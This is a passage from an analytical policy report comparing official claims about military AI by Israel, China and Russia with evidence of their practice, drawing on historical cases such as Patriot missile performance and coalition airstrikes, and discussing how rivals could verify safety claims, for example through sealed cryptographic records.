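The six anonymous officers had first-hand knowledge, gave detailed accounts, and had little to gain by describing their own part in the killings. But reporters chose which officers to quote, and outsiders have not seen the sample or the logs that would show how long reviews took. The New York Times later interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reported that after October 7, 2023, officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. This supports part of Abraham's account, which gave a similar limit for junior militants. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed and said it had followed the law.

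The official statement and the officers' accounts may both be accurate, because the military was describing its directives, which can require an independent examination even if officers spend only 20 seconds on it in practice. If the officers are right, the statement was still an overstatement, because a foreign listener who heard only the directives would badly overestimate the scrutiny.

The number of civilian deaths in Gaza can't show whether Israel's military AI identifies targets accurately. A high toll could result from misidentification, but also from commanders correctly identifying a militant and knowingly bombing a house full of relatives, which better software would not prevent.

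### China

China addresses its claims mainly to other governments. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper on military AI to the UN weapons conference in Geneva, calling on states to keep weapons under human control, to make AI safe, reliable and controllable, and not to seek "absolute military advantage". In its arms control white paper of November 2025, it again called for human control and a prudent approach.

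China's statements on military AI are mostly advice to all countries, with little about what its own military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), does. When China says that states should test their AI carefully, it sounds responsible without claiming that its own tests are good, so the statement is very hard to prove false.

China came closest to claiming restraint in a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, but its proposal was also narrow. The paper proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and evolve by learning beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five, a designer could escape the ban by adding an off switch. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so China would give up little by accepting such a ban.

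China has not published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09 or JSP 936, and outsiders do not know who must approve an autonomous Chinese weapon. Studies of what Chinese specialists write for one another provide some indirect evidence. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), written for CSET, Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles by defence experts. Many of these experts worried that the PLA lacked good battlefield data, that its networks and sensors were vulnerable, and that it could not test AI well enough for commanders to trust it.

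These articles are better evidence than the position paper because their authors were not trying to reassure foreigners. But specialists have their own reasons to emphasise problems, since a researcher who wants money for testing has reason to say that testing is poor. The Chinese state also controls what its officers publish. The articles show that Chinese specialists know AI can be unreliable. The PLA might respond by holding unreliable weapons back, or it might field them anyway to keep up with the United States.

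Chinese companies have advertised autonomy to their customers while Chinese diplomats urged restraint. Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, reports that the manufacturer Ziyan advertised its armed helicopter drone, the Blowfish A2, as capable of autonomous precision strikes. Ziyan may have exaggerated in its sales material, and an export product is weak evidence of what the PLA uses. But the company evidently expected buyers to pay for autonomy.

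China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its statements cannot be checked against a combat record. The government does not appear to have replied to the specialists' doubts. It rarely has to, because no Chinese newspaper or legislative committee publicly asks the PLA such questions.

### Russia

Russia claims less than the other three. In its papers for the Geneva talks, it has argued that existing international humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. These positions are not evidence of how carefully Russia tests its weapons. In a 2019 paper, it argued that highly automated weapons in general could aim more accurately and so hit civilians by accident less often, but it offered no data from its own forces.

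These papers are aimed at other governments that might otherwise agree on a treaty. Russia can block a treaty without their good opinion, so it has less reason than Britain to overstate the safety of its military AI programs.

Evidence of Russian practice comes mainly from wreckage. The House of Commons Defence Committee considered Russian use of AI harder to verify than Ukrainian use, but noted evidence that Russia's loitering munitions use AI to identify targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of one such munition, the V2U. It reported that the drone carries a Chinese-made minicomputer with a powerful Nvidia module, and that its software compares camera images with stored pictures of the terrain to navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals. The agency also said the V2U can search for and select targets by itself.

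The evidence about the hardware is good because the agency could photograph and trace the parts. The claim about target selection is less certain. The same module could support navigation alone, or keep a drone locked on to a target that an operator had already picked, and the circuit board does not show which mode the crew used. Recovered software could reveal more if it survived the crash and specialists could read it. Ukraine also has a motive to stress the most alarming interpretation, because it is at war with Russia and wants to embarrass the companies whose components end up in Russian drones. Russia does not appear to have published a reply.

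Even a complete description of the V2U would not reveal its error rate. Keeping people in control would not necessarily protect civilians either. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had deliberately used drones against civilians in and around Kherson. The drones worked as intended, and their operators could see the victims on live video.

### Why more known gaps need not mean larger gaps

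The gaps between claims and practice that outsiders know about are not a fair sample of those that exist. If these countries were ranked by the number of embarrassing facts available about each, the United States and Britain would look bad, Israel worse, and China rather good, but the ranking would mostly reflect who was investigating them.

Suppose two states each have 20 gaps between what they claim about military AI and what they do. The first has a free press, independent auditors and a legislature that can summon generals, so each gap has a 60 percent chance of becoming public. In the second state the chance is 10 percent. On average, outsiders will know of 12 gaps in the first state and two in the second. They may conclude that the first is six times worse, though the two are equally bad. There is a 12 percent chance (0.9 to the 20th power) that none of the second state's gaps will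 become public.

If the secretive state were much worse, with 60 gaps to the open state's 20, outsiders would still expect to learn of only six of its gaps, half as many as they would learn of in the open state.

An analyst could in principle correct for unequal chances of exposure by dividing each state's number of known gaps by the chance that a gap is exposed. Twelve known gaps at a 60 percent chance of exposure imply a total of 20, as do two known gaps at a 10 percent chance. But nobody knows the second state's chance of exposure. If it could be anywhere from 5 to 20 percent, its two known gaps would imply a total of 10 to 40, and the analyst could not say which state was more careful.

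Whether military safety problems become public depends heavily on a country's institutions, as British experience with the Ajax, an ordinary armoured vehicle, shows. After 33 soldiers reported symptoms during an exercise with the Ajax in November 2025, a parliamentary committee questioned officials and harshly criticised how the ministry expected crews to use it safely, UK Defence Journal reports. Foreigners would probably never hear of a similar incident in China.

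The kind of gap that becomes visible also differs by country. British disclosures mostly concern procedure, because that is what Parliament and the ministry write about. Israeli officers described how they handled targets in wartime. Wreckage shows what Russia builds, but very little about who approved it. Counting a missing training course in Britain and a 20-second review in Israel as one gap each would make no sense, even if the chances of exposure were the same.

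A state can also keep the gap between its claims and its practice small by promising little. Russia has made few claims about its procedures, so careless testing there would contradict few official statements. Britain has promised annual statements, auditable evidence and ethical assessments of every project, so it falls short whenever one organisation is late. A state with no gap could still have the most dangerous weapons, because the size of the gap measures only overstatement.

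Officials who expect an inquiry also have a reason to fix problems or promise less, so open states may have fewer gaps between claims and practice than secretive ones. The example assumed equal gaps to show how misleading the count can be, and it provides no evidence that China's or Russia's gaps are at least as large as Britain's. Because the count can mislead, the small number of documented Chinese failures is also very weak evidence that the PLA is careful.

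## How far official claims have exceeded practice in comparable cases

Nobody has measured how far governments' claims about military AI exceed their practice. But researchers have looked for similar gaps in missile defense, airstrikes, human rights treaties and the promises of AI companies. These cases show how large a gap can be, though they are not a fair sample, because researchers tend to investigate claims they already doubt.

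### Patriot missiles in the 1991 Gulf War

The Patriot is an American air-defense system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In the 1991 Gulf War, American crews used it against the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, claimed 33 successes in 33 attempts, and President George H. W. Bush claimed 41 in 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*

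The Army lowered its official success rate for Patriot missiles against Scuds in the Gulf War from 96 percent in March 1991 to 69 percent in May and 59 percent in April 1992, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, a review by a panel of scientists (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999). The last figure meant that Patriots had destroyed the warheads of 22 of about 44 Scuds, diverted or weakened four and failed against 18.

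The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, then examined the 11 or so cases in which the Army was most confident that it had destroyed a warhead. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reported strong evidence, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for only about 9 percent of all engagements, or roughly four Scuds. Another 16 percent had weaker support, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close.

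The true success rate could be higher than 9 percent, but GAO concluded that the Army had not collected the data needed to determine it. The Army still overstated its case by claiming a nearly perfect rate when the actual rate was unknown.

Patriot units did not routinely record their engagements, so the Army relied on weaker evidence. The computer registered a probable kill when an interceptor exploded near a Scud's expected position, even at six times the maximum distance for a likely kill. Analysts also took a lack of damage on the ground as a sign of success, although some units never looked for damage. One engineer did the site inspections for a key report in 24 days, often after the craters had been filled in, according to *Operation Desert Storm*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Davis, 1992). The Army also used a spreadsheet of telephone reports, and in several cases operators had reported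 destroying more warheads than there were missiles.

The word "intercept" also misled people. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) explains that the Army counted an intercept whenever a Patriot exploded within lethal range, whether or not it destroyed the Scud.

The critics' evidence was also limited. MIT researchers Lewis and Postol (1993) studied television footage of Patriot engagements. By their account, they eventually scored 27 to 29 engagements and found 26 to 28 failures and no destroyed warheads. They counted more failures in these engagements, about two-thirds of the total, than the Army counted in all of them. But experts told GAO that news cameras were too slow to show whether a Patriot had hit, and GAO concluded in *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) that the footage could not settle the question.

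Sullivan and colleagues later judged the video method sound, though one of them doubted that the bright object in the footage was always the warhead. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) disputed this review in *Response to Science & Global Security Article "Technical Debate over Patriot Performance"*. Stein worked for Raytheon, which makes the Patriot. The Israeli evidence favors the Patriot's critics, since Israel's former defense minister and its wartime chief of staff both said Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

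The House Committee on Government Operations found in *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992) that the administration and Raytheon had misled the public with definite claims of the missile's success, though it thought Bush and Schwarzkopf had probably not known the claims were false. The Patriot program office and related Army offices produced the official evaluation with help from Raytheon, which the Army had paid $520,000 for its analysis.

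Officials also oversold weapons other than the Patriot. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) described many postwar claims about stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and laser-guided bombs as "overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data, or unverifiable".

The problem with the Patriot's records could recur with military AI, because a targeting system's log can show that a missile struck the recommended building without showing whether the building was a lawful target. The comparison is weaker on motive, because the Army was defending a weapon's effectiveness during a war, when officials also want to maintain morale.

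### The friendly-fire losses of 2003

Patriots did better against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success against nine missiles. It noted that these missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight. But Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

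The official inquiries blamed several failures. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew did not know about, that the system's software defined a hostile missile too broadly, and that the Army had trained its crews to fire early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board described the system's operation as largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with nine enemy missiles and 41,000 allied flights. It recommended giving operators more control.

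The Tornado case also shows that human approval may achieve little. The Patriot crew decided to fire. British investigators thought the crew had about a minute to decide, while an Army study put the time at less than ten seconds. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence because the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement.

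The Army study *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces part of the problem to 1991. Hawley, an Army psychologist, argues that the Patriot's "seeming success" against Scuds encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers had not fully fixed this, and operators were not warned about it in training. If he is right, the Army's exaggerated public claims in 1991 helped mislead its own crews in 2003.

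*Machine Failing* (2024) instead blames too little contact between Army users and software contractors during development. It argues that a better organizational culture would not have prevented the malfunction. The two accounts disagree about the remedy, but both place the main cause years before anyone fired.

The error rate for these losses also depends heavily on the denominator. Two of the 11 American engagements hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 percent. Measured against 41,000 allied flights, the same two losses give a rate of about one in 20,000. Both figures are accurate, but an official who wanted to reassure an ally would choose the second.

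### Airstrikes against Islamic State

The American-led coalition against Islamic State reported that 89 of its more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157. In *The Uncounted*, a New York Times Magazine investigation, Khan and Gopal (2017) found a rate of about one in five, 31 times the reported rate.

The two journalists chose three areas of northern Iraq that Islamic State had held and tried to examine every airstrike there, 103 in all. Starting from reports of civilian deaths would have left out the strikes that harmed nobody. They visited the sites, interviewed witnesses and asked the coalition to check the locations against its own records.

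They also varied how closely a site had to match a recorded coalition strike. Transform Defence's *The human tragedies of 'precision' bombings* (2018) reports that with a limit of 600 meters, they counted 65 strikes, 15 of which together killed at least 54 civilians. If those 65 were a random sample, the true share of strikes that killed civilians would probably be between 14 and 35 percent, so chance cannot explain the difference from the coalition's rate.

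The choice of places might explain some of the gap. Bombs in towns are more likely to kill civilians than bombs in open desert, and the coalition's 14,000 strikes included both. But if only a quarter of all strikes resembled those in the three areas, and the coalition's figure was right for the rest, the overall rate would be about 5.5 percent, still almost nine times the official one.

American officials answered with general statements about precision. The Real News Network broadcast a clip of Brett McGurk, the American envoy to the coalition, calling the campaign "the most precise air campaign in history". The Week's *America-led airstrikes are killing a staggering number of Iraqi civilians* reported that a Central Command spokesman described it in nearly the same words. Airwars reported that the coalition had not responded publicly to the findings three weeks after they were published.

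The precision claim could be true without contradicting the journalists, because precision describes how close a bomb lands to the point the crew aimed at, and a bomb that lands exactly there can still kill civilians.

The coalition's count of civilian deaths was low partly because it relied mostly on video and its own strike records and rarely used outside reports. The New York Times later obtained Pentagon records and found that officials had dismissed many allegations of civilian deaths with little evaluation. Its reporters also found hundreds of deaths missing from the official count of 1,417 for Iraq and Syria.

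Of the four cases, this is the closest to a claim about the outcomes of AI targeting. If engineers had graded a targeting system against the coalition's records, they would have concluded that 0.6 percent of strikes killed civilians, and could have reported that figure in good faith. Checking it required investigating in person, which the journalists could do only after Islamic State had lost the territory. Few independent investigators could do the same in Iran.

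### Human rights treaties

A government that signs a human rights treaty promises to restrain itself, often to audiences that can't see inside its prisons. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) compared ratification with government repression between 1976 and 1999. It concluded that governments often ratify as "window dressing," a form of decoupling between official commitments and practice, and that some abuses grew worse afterward.

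The study is better evidence that a signature alone is a poor guide to conduct than that ratification makes conduct worse. Conduct could worsen after ratification for reasons other than the treaty. Unrest, for example, might lead a government to sign a treaty to placate foreigners and arrest its opponents in the same year.

Some abusive governments may sign the Convention Against Torture to discourage their opponents. James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff (2011) argue in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* that a dictator who signs and keeps torturing risks prosecution after losing power, and that accepting this risk shows opponents a determination to stay in office. They found that authoritarian leaders who signed tended to stay in power longer.

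Little of this argument applies to military AI, because nobody faces prosecution for breaking a list of AI principles. But it is still a reason not to assume that a promise is meant for the audience its text addresses.

In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss questioned the human rights scores that researchers give governments based on annual reports by monitors such as Amnesty International. He argued that monitors now search harder and count more acts as abuse, so a government that improves can keep the same score. If abuses in a country fell from 100 to 60 a year while the share that monitors report rose from 40 to 70 percent, reported abuses would rise from 40 to 42.

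Fariss's statistical model, which allowed the reporting standard to change over time, showed conduct improving. In later work he found that governments that ratified treaties generally behaved better. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replied in 2018 that the upward trend depends heavily on how the model treats records of mass killings. Better reporting could similarly make military AI appear to be getting less safe. If the US Congress creates a repository of AI failures, the number of known failures will rise even if the weapons become safer.

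### AI companies and the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each question on which they found enough evidence.

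Scores averaged 53 percent and ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. Palantir, the maker of Maven, scored 37 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on this commitment. The paper gives the average for it as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but the individual scores the paper describes fit the lower figure.

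These figures measure disclosure more than conduct. A company scored zero if it did nothing or if it did the work and published nothing. Companies have good reason to keep security measures private. Some scores were also too generous. Several companies received full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound, although they did not make models that produce either.

The companies' publications resemble greenwashing. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the dangers named in the commitments.

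Researchers could score the states that endorsed the Political Declaration in the same way, but a low score would be even weaker evidence that an army's practice fell short of its claims, because an army has more to lose by publishing its tests.

### Who exposed the gaps, and who paid

| Case | Who exposed the gap | How long it took | What happened to the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | MIT researchers, GAO and a House committee | About 18 months from the war to GAO's report | The Army lowered its figure, and the program continued |
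| Airstrikes in Iraq | Two journalists | About three years from the start of the campaign | No public answer at first, then a plan to reduce civilian harm |
| Human rights treaties | Academics using monitors' reports | Often many years | No automatic penalty |
| AI companies | Academics using public documents | About two years | No penalty |

Outsiders exposed most of the overstated claims, and they usually needed evidence the claimant did not control, such as television footage or bomb sites. GAO is a partial exception because it used the Army's own records, but it could see them only because it worked for Congress. A journalist or an ally without that access could not have done the same audit.

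The Army faced few consequences for the exaggeration. Its official figure stayed at 59 percent, and in 1994 the Pentagon turned down an offer from the American Physical Society to study the classified data independently. By 2003 the Pentagon had invested $3 billion in improving the Patriot's missile defense, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). That money went toward fixing the weapon, though it could also look like a reward for failure. William Cohen became the first defense secretary known to have admitted that "The Patriot didn't work" as he left office in January 2001, almost ten years after the war.

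In these cases, the loss L from the earlier model was small even when the overstatement was exposed. If the penalties for overstating the safety of military AI are equally small, a high chance of exposure would not be enough to deter a careless state.

Much of the harm fell on people who had not made the claims. In 2003 they included the crew of an ally's aircraft, though the Army's earlier claims were at most one of several causes.

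### When commitments and exposure changed conduct

Some commitments seem to have had an effect. *Justice Lost*, a later article on human rights law, cites research by Beth Simmons, who found that treaties matter most in countries that have experienced democratic accountability and whose people refuse to let the government turn back. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also found that links to international civil society improved governments' conduct, even where the treaties alone did not. In both findings, a commitment works better when people can use it to press the government that made it.

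After making the White House commitments, which included sharing safety information with governments, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the government's AI Safety Institute direct access to their models for testing. That is a real change in procedure, but Wang and colleagues could not tell which actions the companies would have taken without the commitments.

GAO's questions about its figures also led the Army's Patriot office to stop using the telephone spreadsheet, collect more records from individual units and send a team to Israel to resolve the differences between the two countries' assessments. The Pentagon issued its 2022 plan to protect civilians less than a year after the Times's reporting on airstrikes. By 2025, the department's leaders no longer supported that work, and much of it had been dismantled.

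After the deaths of 2003, the Army ordered a study of how its crews worked with the software, and then tested new software and a new command post meant to give operators a better picture of the airspace. In that test, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often, and Hawley saw many of the same human errors. He reports that the Army, in its request to release the new software, mostly ignored these problems and gave the usual assurances that "all is well with the system".

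## How a rival could tell careful programs from careless ones

A rival government has better evidence than speeches and policy documents. It can read budgets, take apart drones that crash on its territory, and spy. If both governments agree, it can also watch tests or check sealed records. But it cannot audit the Pentagon's files as the GAO did, and in wartime it can rarely send investigators to bomb sites.

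As with the costly signals described earlier, the value of each kind of evidence depends on how hard it is for a careless state to fake and how much a careful state gives away by providing it.

### Open records

The cheapest evidence is in documents that governments publish for their own legislatures and taxpayers.

| Record | What it shows | What a careless state would need to fake it | What a careful state gives away |
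|---|---|---|---|
| Test budgets and staff | Whether the state has the means to follow its procedure | Real money and people, or a new label for other work | The rough size of its testing effort |
| Counts of reviews and waivers | Whether officials use the procedure | A false number, unless someone can check the files | Very little, if it names no weapons |
| Time from contract to fielding | How much time the procedure could have taken | A delay, or an early date for the contract | The pace at which new weapons arrive |
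| Incident reports | Outcomes, and whether anyone investigates them | Invented minor failures, and silence about serious ones | Faults that an enemy could exploit |

Budgets are the hardest of these signals to fake when a legislature votes on them and auditors check the spending. The useful figure is the amount of testing per weapon. The cuts to the Pentagon's test office are evidence of this kind, and any foreign government could read about them. But a budget does not show whether the tests are hard.

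A government can easily publish counts of its weapons reviews, or make them up. If it stated that officials had reviewed twelve weapons, rejected three and waived the review for two, the rejections would be the most informative part, because a review process that never rejects anything may be a formality. But the numbers are good evidence only if a legislature or auditor can see the files behind them.

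A rival can learn more about a program's testing from a short time to fielding than from a long one. A drone that reaches troops six weeks after the contract can hardly have gone through months of field trials, unless its maker had already tested it for another customer. A program that takes six years may have been tested thoroughly, or it may have been delayed by a lack of money.

A low number of reported incidents can be a bad sign. Suppose two armies each fly 10,000 missions with a new drone. One reports 40 malfunctions, with the software version, cause and repair for each, and the other reports none. A new drone is very unlikely to fly 10,000 missions without a malfunction, so the second army is probably not recording them. A careless state could invent 40 reports, but a rival with good radar could check some of them against what it saw.

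### Conduct in the field

Governments have less control over what rivals learn when their weapons are used. An ally whose forces are hit may publish its own inquiry, as Britain did after a US Patriot missile shot down one of its Tornado jets in 2003. A rival may learn more from how the army that made the mistake responds than from the accident itself. Withdrawing a weapon until engineers find the fault leaves an army without it in wartime, and a careless army would rather keep using it.

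A government could fake caution by announcing a halt to a program it already meant to cancel. A real halt also hurts the careful state, because the enemy learns that the weapon has a serious fault and that fewer will be flying for a while.

*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) explains how investigators can use flight logs, video and circuit boards from a crashed drone to judge whether it was operating autonomously. Having no means of receiving remote commands is strong evidence that it was, while having no specialized AI chip is strong evidence that it could not have been. A drone with both a radio link and an AI chip could have been flying in either mode. Encryption and self-destruct devices can also prevent investigators from finding out.

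Wreckage collected over several months could also show how a program handles failures. If early drones share a fault and later ones carry software that corrects it, the program is recording failures and fixing them. A careless state could not fake this pattern without actually fixing its drones.

A rival can also use the speed of an attack to test the claim that a person approves every strike. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a human, or for swarms that split into more independent groups than the available operators could control. If 40 drones attack 40 separate targets within a minute, and radio intercepts show that four people were operating them, each operator had an average of six seconds per target. Kallenborn warns that drones following a preprogrammed route can look similar. Speed also doesn't prove carelessness, since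 a thoroughly tested autonomous weapon would be fast too.

Without wreckage or sensor data, such disputes can go unresolved. In 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. According to Kallenborn, a senior Turkish official denied that anyone had used the drone that way but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology.

### Intelligence

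Spies and intercepts can reveal what governments don't publish, such as failed tests, engineers' complaints about faulty software, and an order to field the weapon anyway. A rival can use this evidence to learn about a program's procedures and sometimes its outcomes. To fake it, a careless state would have to plant false results where its own staff might find and believe them. A careful state discloses nothing voluntarily this way, but it also can't choose which of its secrets leak.

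A single insider can reveal more than years of surveillance. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons program for years after the 1991 Gulf War, and outsiders discovered it only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute, as Coe and Vaynman recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). For large civilian and military AI projects, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes whistleblower programs as one of several layers of checks. An engineer could reveal that a claimed test never took place, which no satellite would detect, but a disgruntled engineer could also exaggerate.

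The Iraq case also shows the risk of reading too much into missing evidence. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. By 2002, American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence that the programs still existed, but they found this unsurprising because Iraq was skilled at concealment. An analyst who has already decided that a foreign military is careless could similarly mistake a lack of known accidents for a cover-up.

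A rival may know much more than the public but be unable to reveal it. Suppose it has intercepted the radio data from another country's drone trials and knows that the drone mistakes one bus in eight for an army truck. If it announces this, the other country will improve its encryption, and the rival will learn nothing from the next trials. Coe and Vaynman call this kind of problem a "disclosure dilemma". They add that revealing one state's cheating may weaken other states' reasons to comply with an agreement.

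The probability of exposure in the earlier model of overclaiming therefore differs by audience. A rival may learn the truth and quietly change its war plans while allies and voters still believe the claim. The government that overstated its program's safety then fails to fool its rival but loses no credibility with anyone else.

### Cooperative measures

Governments can also agree to share information through confidence-building measures. A well-developed model is the Vienna Document of 2011, which provides for members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, including the United States and Russia, to exchange information about their forces, budgets and plans. It does not cover military AI, but *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes adapting parts of it.

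Telling a neighbor about an accident is the least intrusive of these measures. Miotto imagines a drone whose AI navigation fails, sending it into a rival's airspace, where it looks like an attack. Under the Vienna Document, a state involved in a hazardous military incident should explain it to the others, and each state has a contact for this purpose. A quick and accurate explanation suggests that somebody was monitoring the drone. But a careless state can also give one, and an aggressive state can describe a deliberate intrusion as a malfunction. Notification is better evidence of care when a state reports failures that its rival could not have seen.

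RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) considers incident reporting and risk-management protocols safer subjects for cooperation with China than technical matters, because technical cooperation might help China advance its AI. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls for incident notification and joint verification between the United States and China.

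Armies could also compare their testing methods without revealing how their weapons performed. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of safety research and concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. Some joint evaluations of AI models are riskier because they involve secrets about other weapons, and one side could hide a backdoor in jointly developed software.

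The Cold War offers a precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the bombs. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines such transfers.

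A careless army could copy the test handbook, but its engineers might reveal in conversation that they had not run the tests if they could not describe the problems that anyone running them would encounter.

A rival can learn about a program by observing a trial of its equipment. The Vienna Document requires a state that deploys a new type of major weapon to demonstrate it to the others. Miotto would extend this to equipment with AI, such as an armored vehicle that plans its own route, without requiring the host to share the software. But the host would choose the course and the weather. A vehicle that fails one hard run in five would still have a 51 percent chance of completing three hard runs in a row. If the observers chose 20 hard runs themselves, it would have about a 1 percent chance of completing them all. Those runs would also show the observers where the vehicle gets stuck, which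 they could use in a war.

An outside evaluator could run the same trials and tell the rival only whether the vehicle passed. A careless state would then have to deceive the evaluator, perhaps by supplying different software from what its troops use. The careful state would have to trust the evaluator to keep its weapon's faults secret, and the rival would have to trust the evaluator's verdict. For a treaty on autonomous weapons, Altmann favors verification by an international organization, like the one that verifies the ban on chemical weapons, over having states inspect one another.

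### Sealed records

A state can also commit to a record now and show it later by using a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short code, or fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the file or find another file with the same fingerprint. If an army publishes the fingerprint of a test report today and releases the report in two years, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check whether the army has altered the report.

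Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed a scheme of this kind for North Korea's nuclear sites. Several of its features would suit test reports too:

- **A secret random number in each record.** If a record said only "passed" or "failed", a rival could compute both fingerprints and see which one matched. The random number makes guessing useless.
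- **A random number from the rival.** Including it proves that the state sealed the record after receiving the number. The publication date proves that the state sealed it no later than that day.
- **A tree of fingerprints.** The state combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results, until only one is left to publish. With four reports, it can later open the fourth by supplying that report, the fingerprint of the third, and the combined fingerprint of the other two. The rival can check the result without learning what is in the three closed reports.
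- **Two hash functions.** Each side proposes one it trusts, and the state combines them so that the seal holds if either function is secure.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a more recent design that links successive records so that inspectors can follow each warhead over time. The design also uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a sealed declaration obeys a treaty's limits without revealing its contents. An army might use the same technique to prove that every software version in service has a test report, without releasing the reports.

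Altmann and Mark Gubrud proposed sealing records of attacks. The control station would store the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands, while the drone would separately record when it fired. An international organization would receive only digital fingerprints of these files. Months later, it would ask for some of the originals, either at random or because an attack looked suspicious. Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. Even without a treaty, a trusted intermediary could hold the fingerprints.

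Records like these could show details of procedure, such as whether an operator looked at a target for 20 seconds or ten minutes, but they would not show who was inside the building. Outsiders could not establish such procedural details about the Israeli and American targeting systems.

Random checks are good at catching widespread cheating but often miss rare cheating. If a state had doctored 10 percent of its records, a rival that opened 30 at random would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one doctored record. If the state had doctored only 1 percent, the chance would be 26 percent.

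A seal also does not prove that the record was true. A careless state could stage a video, seal a false test report or leave out an embarrassing attack. Omissions are easier to catch if the rival can ask about particular events. Philippe and colleagues divide a map of North Korea into 151,200 points and give every point, including empty ones, a place in the tree. If American intelligence suspected a site, North Korea could show whether it had declared anything there, without revealing its other sites. A rival that had seen a drone strike could likewise name the time and place and ask for the matching record.

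### What governments have accepted so far

Official interest in these measures has grown but produced few commitments. In June 2025 the UN secretary-general published a first report on military AI, which encouraged states to consider regional transparency and confidence-building measures. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) notes that only 31 member states had sent in their views. In December the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a resolution that set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. The United States and Russia were again opposed.

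Experts could make practical suggestions at the exchanges. Arguello's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* builds on remarks made there and covers communication about incidents and the auditing of systems that states buy. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the secretary-general has also asked an advisory board to study confidence-building measures in general during 2026 and 2027.

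None of these steps requires a government to report an accident or admit an observer. Miotto thinks Russia's war against Ukraine makes states unlikely to update the Vienna Document soon, and recommends voluntary measures instead. Nuclear arms control has also weakened. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Transparency against security

A careful state may have good reasons to refuse most of these measures. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring has to meet two requirements at once. It must reveal enough for the rival to catch cheating, but not so much about the other state's forces that the rival would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both requirements.

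Suppose a rival will believe a state's safety claim only if it has at least a 60 percent chance of detecting skipped tests. If any inspection with more than a 40 percent chance of detection would also expose the weapon's weak points, the two sides cannot agree, even if the state has never skipped a test. If sealed records raised that limit to 70 percent, any inspection with a 60 to 70 percent chance of detection would work.

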